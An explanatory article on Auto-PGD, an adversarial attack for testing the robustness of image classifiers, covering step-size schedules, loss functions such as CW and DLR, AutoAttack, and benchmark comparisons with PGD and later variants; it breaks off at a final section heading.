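# Auto-PGD: an adversarial attack that sets its own step size

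## What is an adversarial attack, and where does the standard one go wrong?

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a method for finding small changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen introduced it in 2020 in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It modifies an older method, projected gradient descent (PGD), so that the user chooses only how many steps it may take.

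Adversarial attacks are mainly used to test "defenses", meaning classifiers built or trained to withstand them. Researchers have proposed many defenses, and most have turned out weaker than their inventors reported. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) blame much of this on how hard the tests are to carry out properly.

### The terms

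Take an image that a classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is a slightly changed copy of it, within a stated limit, that the same classifier labels wrongly. The threat model sets the limit: it is the set of changes an attack may make, usually all those whose size is at most some number ε. Size can mean several things, and four measures, called norms, are in common use:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value.
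- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- L0 is the number of values (or pixels) changed.

A change that raises one pixel value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and touches nothing else has an L∞ size of 0.04, an L2 size of 0.05, an L1 size of 0.07 and an L0 size of 2. Limits on L∞ and L2 size permit faint changes spread over the whole image, while limits on L1 and L0 size favour changes concentrated in a few places. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model robust to spread-out changes may be much weaker against concentrated ones. Real attackers need not respect any of these limits. Carlini and colleagues still think testing within them is useful, because a classifier that fails under such a narrow threat model will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

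A full threat model also includes what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and works from the classifier's answers to queries, or from a substitute model. PGD and APGD are white-box attacks. Either kind of attack can be untargeted, where any wrong class counts as success, or targeted, where the attacker pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class.

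### Projected gradient descent

Finding an adversarial example is a search problem, and the usual way to make it tractable is to turn it into an optimisation problem. Choose a loss L, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and look for the allowed image z with the highest loss:

maximise L(z) subject to ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε, with every pixel value of z between 0 and 1,

where x is the original image. For a neural network no formula gives the maximum, so an attack has to climb towards it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an early attack by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one large step. PGD takes many smaller ones:

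xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · d(xₖ)).

Here η is the step size, d(xₖ) is a direction computed from the gradient at the current image, and P is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point in it. For L∞, the projection clips each pixel value to its allowed range. For L2, it shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε.

The direction depends on the norm. A small move v raises the loss by roughly the inner product g·v, where g is the gradient, so the best move of a given size maximises this product. Under L∞ the size limit applies to each pixel value separately, so every value should move by the full η, up where g is positive and down where it is negative. That gives the step η · sign(g). Under L2 the limit applies to the total length of the move, so the best step follows the normalised gradient, η · g/‖g‖₂. In both cases the size of the step depends only on η, not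 on the magnitude of the gradient.

PGD became well known through *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), presented at ICLR in 2018. Others had already iterated FGSM, but Mądry and colleagues made the attack part of a training problem, in which the goal is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the highest loss any allowed change can cause. In practice, this means generating adversarial examples with PGD during training and training the classifier on them, which is called adversarial training. In 2020, Croce and Hein counted it among the few defenses that nobody had yet defeated.

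Mądry and colleagues also examined how well PGD solves the inner problem. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Random restarts, in much smaller numbers, are a standard part of the method. The tester reruns the attack from a new random point in the allowed set and counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. On their classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, running a 40-step attack 20 times instead of once lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% but took twenty times the computation.

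### Why a weak attack flatters a defense

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but when an attack fails, a better one might still have found an example. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

Mądry and colleagues, for example, adversarially trained a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. The gap between attacks can be much wider. In an earlier paper, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), Croce and Hein, with Jonas Rauber, found a difference of over 22 percentage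 points between PGD and a stronger attack on one MNIST classifier. As Scionis and colleagues note, a high score may come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

Some classifiers make attacks fail without being robust, because their gradients are useless for finding the adversarial examples that exist. This is called gradient masking. To check for it, Carlini and colleagues suggest comparing an attack that uses no gradients with one that does. If the attack without gradients does better, masking is very likely.

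### The trouble with a fixed step

Most users of PGD pick one step size and keep it for the whole run. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and 7 steps of 2 brightness levels (out of 255) on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, still used a fixed step size, taking 20 steps of ε/4 with three restarts, and described the step size as in line with common practice.

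Croce and Hein found three weaknesses in this scheme: it uses a fixed step size, does not adapt to the iteration budget (the number of steps the attack may take), and does not respond to the attack's progress.

A fixed step size η does not guarantee convergence, even on well-behaved problems with a single peak. An L∞ step moves each pixel value by exactly η unless the projection changes the move, so near a peak the attack can keep jumping back and forth over it. If η is small, the attack may have too few steps to cross the allowed range. For example, seven steps of 2 move a pixel value at most 14 levels, but the range can be 16 levels wide.

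No single step size suits every classifier. Croce and Hein ran PGD with 100 steps and five restarts at several step sizes on dozens of published defenses. One CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 17.04% with a step of ε/10 and 4.39% with a step of 2ε. Another had 5.96% with ε/4 and 17.23% with 2ε. A tester who chose 2ε based on the first network would have overstated the second network's robustness almost threefold.

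Published claims have gone wrong in this way. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tests a defense made of several networks, whose inventors had reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tripling the step size cut this to 26%, then raising the number of iterations to 250 cut it to 10%, and three repeats per image cut it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong and works back towards the original, fooled the defense on the remaining images. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a similar problem with tabular cybersecurity data. The conventional step size, the largest ε divided by the number of steps, gave the weakest PGD attack tried. It was weaker even than FGSM, the one-step attack PGD is meant to improve on, and PGD overtook FGSM only when the step was at least five times as large.

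The iteration budget should help determine the step size, since an attack with 1,000 steps can explore for longer than one with 20. But standard PGD ignores the budget, so from the same starting point both attacks take the same first 20 steps. Croce and Hein observed that the loss levels off after a few iterations, except with extremely small steps, which gave no better results. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same early plateau and taken it, together with the tight clustering of final losses, as a sign that PGD was solving the problem well. Croce and Hein think instead that the attack often stalls below the attainable loss, and evidence from a third group supports them, at least on MNIST. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and found that going from 100 to 500 PGD steps lowered robust accuracy only from 92.52% to 91.91%.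 When they drew a random step size for each pixel at each iteration, 100 steps were enough to reach 91.68%, so the iteration count alone is a poor measure of an attack's strength. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of random step sizes at 100 steps was less than 0.1 percentage points.

Standard PGD also never checks whether the loss is rising, so it continues in the same way even after spending fifty steps bouncing between two points. APGD deals with all three problems by starting with a large step and halving it when progress stalls.

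### When the loss gives no direction

A better step size cannot help if the loss itself gives no usable direction. A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest. To turn logits z into probabilities it computes pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Number the classes so that the correct one is class 1. The cross-entropy loss, which PGD normally uses, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability:

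CE = −log p₁ = −z₁ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇CE = (p₁ − 1)∇z₁ + p₂∇z₂ + p₃∇z₃ + …

So the attack pushes the correct logit down with weight 1 − p₁ and pushes each wrong logit up with a weight equal to that class's probability. As the classifier's confidence in the correct class, p₁, approaches 1, all these weights approach zero. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because PGD discards the gradient's magnitude, but on a computer the gradient can round to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

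Suppose an image has logits (10, 8, 4) for three classes, and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 0.88, 0.119 and 0.002, and the weights in the gradient are −0.121, 0.119 and 0.002, which give the attack a clear direction. If we multiply every logit by 100, they become (1000, 800, 400). Relative to the correct class, the second class now has a score of exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, and the third is smaller still. Single precision, the usual 32-bit number format, cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so both scores are rounded to zero. The correct class then gets a probability of exactly 1, and all three weights become zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it stays where it started. But multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the two classifiers make the same decision on every image and have the same adversarial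 examples.

Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 defense published by Matan Atzmon and colleagues. They divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then attacked 1,000 test images with 100 iterations of L∞ PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with ε = 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits was enough to make the robustness estimate much more accurate.

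Their other tests of the same network show how large the error was. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. PGD on cross-entropy left 78.94%, whichever of three step sizes they used, and APGD on cross-entropy left 78.94% as well. Replacing the loss brought the figure down to about 40%. The replacement was the CW loss, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit:

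CW = max(z₂, z₃, …) − z₁.

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and it involves no exponentials. In the example, it equals −2 before the multiplication and −200 after, and its gradient points in the same direction both times.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, got nearly the same figures for what appears to be the same network: 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the CW loss. When they kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits at each step by the gap between the top two, they got 40.15%, which is good evidence that arithmetic caused the difference. They add that rounding can distort the gradient even when the gradient does not vanish.

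Such an extreme failure is unusual. On most of the other CIFAR-10 networks that Yu and colleagues tested under L∞, switching from cross-entropy to the CW loss lowered robust accuracy by one to three points, and on a few the switch raised it slightly. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that PGD on cross-entropy overstated robustness by more than 7 points compared with stronger attacks for 4 of 19 models. One cause was very large logits, and another was logits so close to zero that the loss hardly changed between iterations.

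APGD can still have this problem when it runs on cross-entropy. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports an L∞ attack with ε = 255/255, which lets it set every pixel to any value and so, in principle, replace the image with one from the other class. Even after extensive tuning, APGD on cross-entropy could not reduce one classifier's accuracy to 0%. The researchers switched to a plain difference of logits, which is the same as the CW loss.

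The CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so a sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein's DLR loss removes this dependence by dividing the CW loss by another difference of logits.

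## How does Auto-PGD choose its step size, and does it beat other attacks?

APGD is PGD with a shrinking step size, a momentum term, and a rule for returning to the best point found so far.

### A single step

Each iteration begins with an ordinary PGD step from the current image xₖ to a point zₖ₊₁. APGD then mixes this step with the previous move and applies the projection P again:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · (zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + (1 − α) · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

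With α = 0.75, the new move is three quarters of the PGD step plus one quarter of the previous move. Croce and Hein added this second part, the momentum term, because the early steps are very large and they wanted each one to keep some of the direction of the one before. The first iteration has no previous move, so it is a plain PGD step.

The starting step size is 2ε. Under an L∞ limit, each pixel value can lie anywhere from ε below its original value to ε above it, so a step of 2ε takes a value from one end of this range to the other. From anywhere in between, the step overshoots the end and the projection clips the value back to it. As long as the step size stays at 2ε, every pixel value in zₖ₊₁ is therefore at one of its two limits, unless its gradient is exactly zero. Momentum reduces the move, so a value that starts at its lower limit and did not move in the previous iteration goes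 only three quarters of the way to its upper limit.

### When APGD halves the step

APGD reviews its progress only at checkpoints, which it works out in advance from the iteration budget N. Checkpoint j falls at iteration pⱼN, rounded up, where p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and

pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max(pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06).

The first period takes up 22% of the budget. Each later period is shorter than the one before it by 3% of the budget, down to a minimum of 6%.

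At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. (Croce and Hein call this fraction ρ and set it to 0.75.)
2. APGD did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches failures that the first can miss. For example, if the loss repeatedly rises in nine small steps and then falls back in one large step, 90% of the steps raise the loss, but it never exceeds its earlier maximum.

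Each time APGD halves its step size, it goes back to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Smaller steps cover a smaller neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best point found.

With a budget of 100 iterations and ε = 8/255 (the usual L∞ setting for CIFAR-10), the first step size is 16/255, or 16 brightness levels. The table gives the rest of the schedule, and its last column shows the step size if APGD halves it at every checkpoint.

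| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Rises in loss needed to pass condition 1 | Step size after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8/255 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4/255 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2/255 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1/255 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5/255 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25/255 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125/255 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625/255 |

Auto-PGD can halve its step size at most eight times, and the last halving comes too late to matter. It may halve the step size fewer times in a run that keeps making progress.

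The schedule is meant to move the attack gradually from exploring the whole allowed set to approaching one local maximum of the loss. Large steps explore the set quickly but overshoot, while small steps raise the loss more reliably but by less each time. Croce and Hein made the first exploration period long because random restarts help ordinary PGD so much, which suggests that the starting region matters.

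APGD explores for longer when its iteration budget is larger. With 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220, compared with iteration 22 for a budget of 100. In Croce and Hein's tests, runs with larger budgets raised the loss more slowly but reached a higher final loss. A tester therefore has to fix the budget beforehand, because the first 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run are not equivalent to a run planned for 100.

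APGD has several constants, including α, ρ and the numbers in the checkpoint formula, although it is often described as parameter-free. Croce and Hein acknowledge that these constants could be adjusted, but they fixed them so that users would not have to.

### Cycles in ordinary PGD

The loops that condition 2 guards against are common in PGD with a fixed step. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) studied them under L∞ limits in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*. Each PGD step depends only on the current point, so an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same steps forever. Fixed-size steps, combined with clipping, leave few places to land, which makes exact returns more likely. Often the nearest adversarial example lies just outside the allowed set, and the attack jumps back and forth between two boundary points on either side of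 that example.

In one example on a CIFAR-10 network, the cosine similarity between successive gradient signs settled at about 0.7. Since every entry was +1 or −1, about 15% of them flipped at each step. The remaining pixel values must have been stuck at their limits, or the attack would not have returned to the same point.

Doldo and colleagues use this to save time. Their version of PGD stores a short fingerprint (a hash) of every point it visits and stops when one repeats. It also stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example, unlike the standard PGD implementations in three widely used libraries. Their version gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run, with up to 96% less computation.

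The shortcut does not apply directly to APGD, because APGD's next step also depends on the previous move and the current step size. APGD handles cycles by changing the step size. A two-point cycle raises the loss on only half of its steps, so condition 1 would already trigger this change at the next checkpoint.

### APGD against PGD

Croce and Hein first compared the attacks on four adversarially trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, and ran APGD with budgets from 25 to 1,000 iterations. APGD reached a higher loss than PGD at every budget and almost always a lower robust accuracy.

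Their step-size tests, described earlier, were part of a larger comparison on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. They attacked each network with APGD and with six versions of PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts, and they repeated the comparison with three losses. The table shows the number of networks on which APGD beat all six versions. It also gives average robust accuracy under APGD and under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the PGD version that most often did best.

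| Loss | Networks where APGD beat all six | Average, PGD (momentum, ε/4) | Average, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

This test is demanding because APGD competes with whichever of six PGD settings worked best for each network. But its wins are mostly small. With cross-entropy, APGD's advantage over PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 was at most a quarter of a percentage point on about half the networks. Most of the average advantage comes from a few large differences, such as one network where accuracy was 4.48% under APGD and 13.33% under this version of PGD. On each of the six networks trained against L2 attacks, APGD was within 0.05 points of the best version of PGD.

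Doldo and colleagues report that APGD often performs about as well as fixed-step PGD or worse, and that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fixed-step PGD usually comes within one percentage point of a set of attacks that requires much more computation. This conflicts with Croce and Hein's claim that APGD is consistently better, but less with their figures, which also show the two attacks performing almost equally well on many networks. The stronger argument for APGD is that a tester does not know in advance which fixed step size will work, and a bad choice can make the attack much weaker.

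APGD also lost clearly in some cases, nearly all on networks where PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε. On one CIFAR-10 network, with cross-entropy, PGD with that step left 62.52% accuracy and APGD left 69.36%. Croce and Hein think these defenses mask their gradients, so following the gradient carefully helps little, and PGD with such a large step works as a kind of informed random search. Both figures greatly overestimated the network's robustness, since AutoAttack, the set of four attacks Croce and Hein built around APGD, left only 36.45%.

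Their results suggest that momentum weakens APGD here more than the shrinking step does. On the same network, PGD with a step of 2ε and momentum left 68.88% accuracy, almost the same as APGD. The pattern is the same on the four other CIFAR-10 networks where plain PGD with a 2ε step beat APGD by more than two points. This is only indirect evidence, because Croce and Hein did not test APGD without momentum on these networks. The comparison also tests APGD as a whole, so it does not show how much the halving rule, the momentum and the return to the best point each contribute.

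### AttackBench: equal budgets and many implementations

People who invent attacks usually choose the networks, budgets and rival implementations for their own comparisons. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these choices. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, each with its default settings, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Several of these researchers had invented competing attacks, so they had no obvious reason to favour APGD.

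Each attack may make at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, which computes the classifier's output, or a backward pass, which computes the gradient. A PGD step needs one of each, so PGD can take about 1,000 steps.

AttackBench does not measure robust accuracy at a single ε. It looks for the smallest change with which each attack can fool the classifier on each image, and plots robust accuracy against ε. A stronger attack gives a curve that falls faster, so the area A under it is smaller. For reference, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful change found by any attack on each image, which gives a curve with area A\*. If ε₀ is the size at which this reference curve reaches zero, and B is the accuracy on unaltered images multiplied by ε₀, then

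optimality = (B − A) / (B − A\*).

For example, if B = 9, A\* = 3 and A = 3.6, the optimality is 5.4/6, or 90%. The final score is the average over all networks.

APGD looks for any adversarial example within a given ε and does not try to make the change small, so AttackBench runs it ten times per image at different values of ε. AttackBench doubles or halves ε until it has an upper and a lower bound on the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds, then narrows the gap. All ten runs share the 2,000 queries, which leaves about 100 steps for each.

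Despite this handicap, APGD did well. The table shows its score and rank, based on the best implementation of each attack. "Targeted APGD" targets several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

| Norm and dataset | APGD | Targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% (2nd) | 97.6% (1st) |
| L∞, ImageNet | 97.0% (5th) | 99.2% (1st) |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 92.9% (level with 1st) | 92.2% (3rd) |
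| L2, ImageNet | 95.9% (5th) | 98.1% (2nd) |

DDN, which Rony and others designed to find small L2 changes, led both L2 rankings. No attack that ranked first under any norm used a fixed step size.

Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, the best implementation of ordinary PGD averaged about 93%, about four points below APGD. More than half of that gap comes from one network that masks its gradients, where PGD scored 81.9% and APGD 93.2%. Masking can evidently help or hurt APGD relative to PGD, depending on the defense and on PGD's step size.

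The choice of software library mattered far more than the choice between APGD and PGD. On CIFAR-10 under L∞, APGD scored 97.5% in Croce and Hein's code but 77.5% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library. Under L1, the score fell from 90.9% to about 26%. Cinà and colleagues trace the difference to the default number of runs from different starting points, which is five in ART and one in the original. With five runs at every ε, ART's version used up its queries before it could try smaller values. The lower scores result from the benchmark's query limit, not an error in ART. A tester who attacks at one fixed ε and has enough computing power would normally benefit from the extra runs.

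On ImageNet, the original code did badly, scoring 39.1% under L∞ and 36.2% under L2, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97.0% and 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original defaults to cross-entropy and AdvLib to the DLR loss. This difference may contribute, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points, because the original scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 with the same default loss. Also, when Croce and Hein attacked an ImageNet network at a fixed ε, APGD reduced its accuracy to 30.9% with cross-entropy and 32.0% with the DLR loss, so cross-entropy worked slightly better.

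In a third library, TorchAttacks, APGD made about one forward pass per image and no backward passes when it processed CIFAR-10 images in batches, so it cannot have followed any gradient. When it processed images one at a time, it matched the original. If a paper names only APGD and not the implementation, its results may therefore come from a much weaker attack than the original.

AttackBench's scores are useful for ranking attacks, but they can't be converted into robust accuracy at a particular ε. They also depend on which attacks are included, so adding a stronger attack would lower them all.

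### Changing the direction of the step

APGD's main innovation concerns the size of the step. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept its step-size rule unchanged and replaced the direction. Their attack, Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), adapts a classical optimisation method. It drops APGD's momentum term and moves along the sign of

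sₖ = gₖ + βₖ · sₖ₋₁,

where gₖ is the current gradient and sₖ₋₁ the previous direction. The weight βₖ depends on how the gradient has just changed. With y = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ,

βₖ = −(gₖ · y) / (sₖ₋₁ · y).

APGD always gives the previous move the same weight. In ACG the weight varies from step to step and can be negative, so the direction can change more sharply.

The comparison between ACG and APGD used 64 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, under L∞, with 100 iterations and five restarts for each attack. ACG found adversarial examples for more images than APGD on 63 of the 64 networks with the CW loss, and on all 64 with the DLR loss. With the CW loss, the margin was at most 1.2 percentage points on every network but one, where robust accuracy was about 50.3% under APGD and 44.2% under ACG. A single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three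 quarters of the networks, and an iteration takes about the same time in both attacks.

Yamamura and colleagues attribute ACG's advantage to a wider search. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 networks, the highest-scoring wrong class changed at least once during the attack for 42% of images under ACG but only 1.4% under APGD, which mostly keeps pushing towards the wrong class it started with. When ACG succeeded on an image that APGD had failed on, the two attacks had ended up pushing towards different classes 96% of the time.

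They also switched directions partway through a run, on the network with the largest gap. Starting with ACG's direction and changing to the gradient later kept the whole advantage, while the reverse order lost nearly all of it. So the advantage comes from the early phase with large steps, which APGD reserves for exploration. APGD's step sizes allow a wide search, but its direction seems to make little use of them.

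Because both attacks use the same step-size rule, this is good evidence that the direction matters, but it doesn't show whether the rule is the best available. A successor called ReACG partly tests this. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) limited βₖ when it became very large and used an automatic search on five CIFAR-10 networks to change the constants in the checkpoint formula from 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 to 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 43, 62, 70, 78, 86 and 94, so the attack keeps its largest step for almost twice as long.

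On 30 more recent RobustBench networks, with 100 iterations and no restarts, ReACG gave the lowest robust accuracy of the three attacks on 25 with the CW loss and on 28 with the DLR loss. It typically beat APGD by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The new checkpoints alone changed ACG's results by only about 0.1 points on most of the nine networks where the researchers tested them separately, which suggests that Croce and Hein's original constants were reasonable. The new checkpoints also suit short runs better than long ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ReACG typically beat ACG with up to about 200 iterations but did worse with 400 or more.

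These comparisons come from the papers that introduced ACG and ReACG, and they cover only untargeted L∞ attacks with two losses. AttackBench included neither attack. APGD still won on three defenses that each combine two networks when using the CW loss, and on two of those three when using the DLR loss. Even on these defenses, ReACG succeeded on some images where APGD failed, so running both attacks would probably give a lower robust accuracy than running either alone.

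## What do the DLR loss and AutoAttack add, and what can they miss?

Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to remove the dependence on the scale of the logits that cross-entropy and the CW loss share. The DLR loss stays the same if every logit is multiplied by the same positive number or has the same number added to it.

### The DLR loss

Let h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ h₃ ≥ … be the logits sorted from highest to lowest, and let class 1 again be the correct class. Then

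DLR = (max(z₂, z₃, …) − z₁) / (h₁ − h₃).

The DLR loss divides the CW loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change it. For the logits (10, 8, 4), the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 4) = −1/3. For (1000, 800, 400), it is −200/600, which is also −1/3.

The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make the loss constant while the classifier is right. In that case, h₁ is the correct logit and h₂ is the highest incorrect one, so dividing by h₁ − h₂ would always give −1 and the gradient would be zero. With h₃, the loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive when it is wrong.

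An attack can raise the DLR loss by bringing the closest rival's logit nearer to the correct class's or by lowering the third-highest logit. Croce and Hein wanted this bias towards points where one rival's logit is close to the correct class's. But the loss can also rise when the attack has made no progress. If the logits change from (10, 8, 4) to (10, 8, 0), the loss rises from −1/3 to −1/5, although the correct class still leads by 2.

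For a targeted attack on class t, the loss is

targeted DLR = (zₜ − z₁) / (h₁ − (h₃ + h₄)/2).

Using h₃ alone in the denominator would fail whenever the target is the third-ranked class. With logits (10, 8, 4, 2) and the third class as the target, dividing by h₁ − h₃ gives −6/6 = −1, and the loss would stay at −1 until the ranking changed. Using the average of the third and fourth logits instead gives −6/7, and the loss then varies with the logits.

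The untargeted DLR loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs at least four. On a two-class problem, a tester has to use another loss, such as CW.

Croce and Hein compared DLR with CW on the 43 L∞ networks described earlier, using both PGD and APGD. CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. On average the two were within about a point of each other, so DLR mainly helps by avoiding large failures on some networks. On the networks trained against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

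### Targeted runs, and a cheaper alternative

APGD is usually stronger when it targets several wrong classes in turn. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted runs on the DLR loss with nine targeted runs, one for each of the wrong classes that scored highest on the original image. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The largest reduction was from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST, the untargeted runs usually did slightly better.

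Yamamura and colleagues found that untargeted APGD rarely changes the wrong class it pushes towards, which likely explains why targeting nine classes helps. The attack then tries directions it would otherwise leave out, but it needs nine runs.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity obtained most of the benefit with an untargeted attack. Their simplest version uses cross-entropy to compute the initial gradient, before the main loop, and then switches to DLR. Their best version, A+, adds a few steps at the start of the main loop that push each image away from whichever class currently ranks tenth. Once the tenth-ranked classes stabilize, it continues with ordinary DLR.

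The table shows their results on one CIFAR-10 network, with 100 steps per run.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| A+ | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

Starting with DLR and switching to cross-entropy left 69.55%, so the order matters. A+ was slightly weaker than targeted APGD on all twelve networks, by under 0.2 points on eleven of them and by 0.7 points on the other, a house-number classifier.

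Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest using their attack, A+, in AutoAttack in place of APGD with DLR. This would save time if A+ replaced the targeted runs, but it would add almost nothing if they were kept. On every network they tested, combining targeted APGD with A+ gave a result within 0.1 points of combining it with ordinary untargeted DLR. Most of these networks were conventional adversarially trained ones, so the results are weak evidence about whether A+ would be as reliable as targeted APGD on less conventional defenses.

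### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

1. APGD on cross-entropy, untargeted, with one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 steps for each of nine target classes.
3. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, also with 100 steps for each of nine targets. It looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between the correct class and the target, which it approximates at each step by a flat surface.
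4. Square Attack, a black-box attack by Maksym Andriushchenko and others, with one run of 5,000 queries. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using only the classifier's scores.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Combining them helps because some classifiers resist some of these attacks almost completely, though in Croce and Hein's tests at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar scores can also succeed on different images. On one CIFAR-10 network, targeted APGD left 29.73% accuracy and FAB left 29.10%, but all four attacks together left 26.93%.

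Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks (ones that always give the same output for the same image) from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure on 48 of them, by more than 10 points on 13 and more than 30 points on 8. In the most extreme case, an MNIST defense fell from a published 64.25% to 0%. On the remaining network, AutoAttack gave 52.84%, slightly higher than the 52.81% the original paper had reported using a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not drops of 30 points.

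The next table compares the four attacks. An attack's worst shortfall is the largest gap, on any one network, between the accuracy it left and the lowest accuracy any of the four left.

| Attack | Networks where it alone beat the published figure | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 45 of 49 | 12 points |
| FAB | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
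| Square Attack | 17 of 49 | 89 points |

Croce and Hein put Square Attack's worst shortfall at 70 points, but on one network in their appendix it left 88.55% accuracy where targeted APGD left 0.01%. APGD on cross-entropy had a similar worst failure, leaving 89.48% on a network that targeted APGD broke completely. Targeted APGD is the most dependable of the four attacks, but Square Attack gave the best results on MNIST and exposed a defense that the other three could not.

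### A defense that Square Attack exposed

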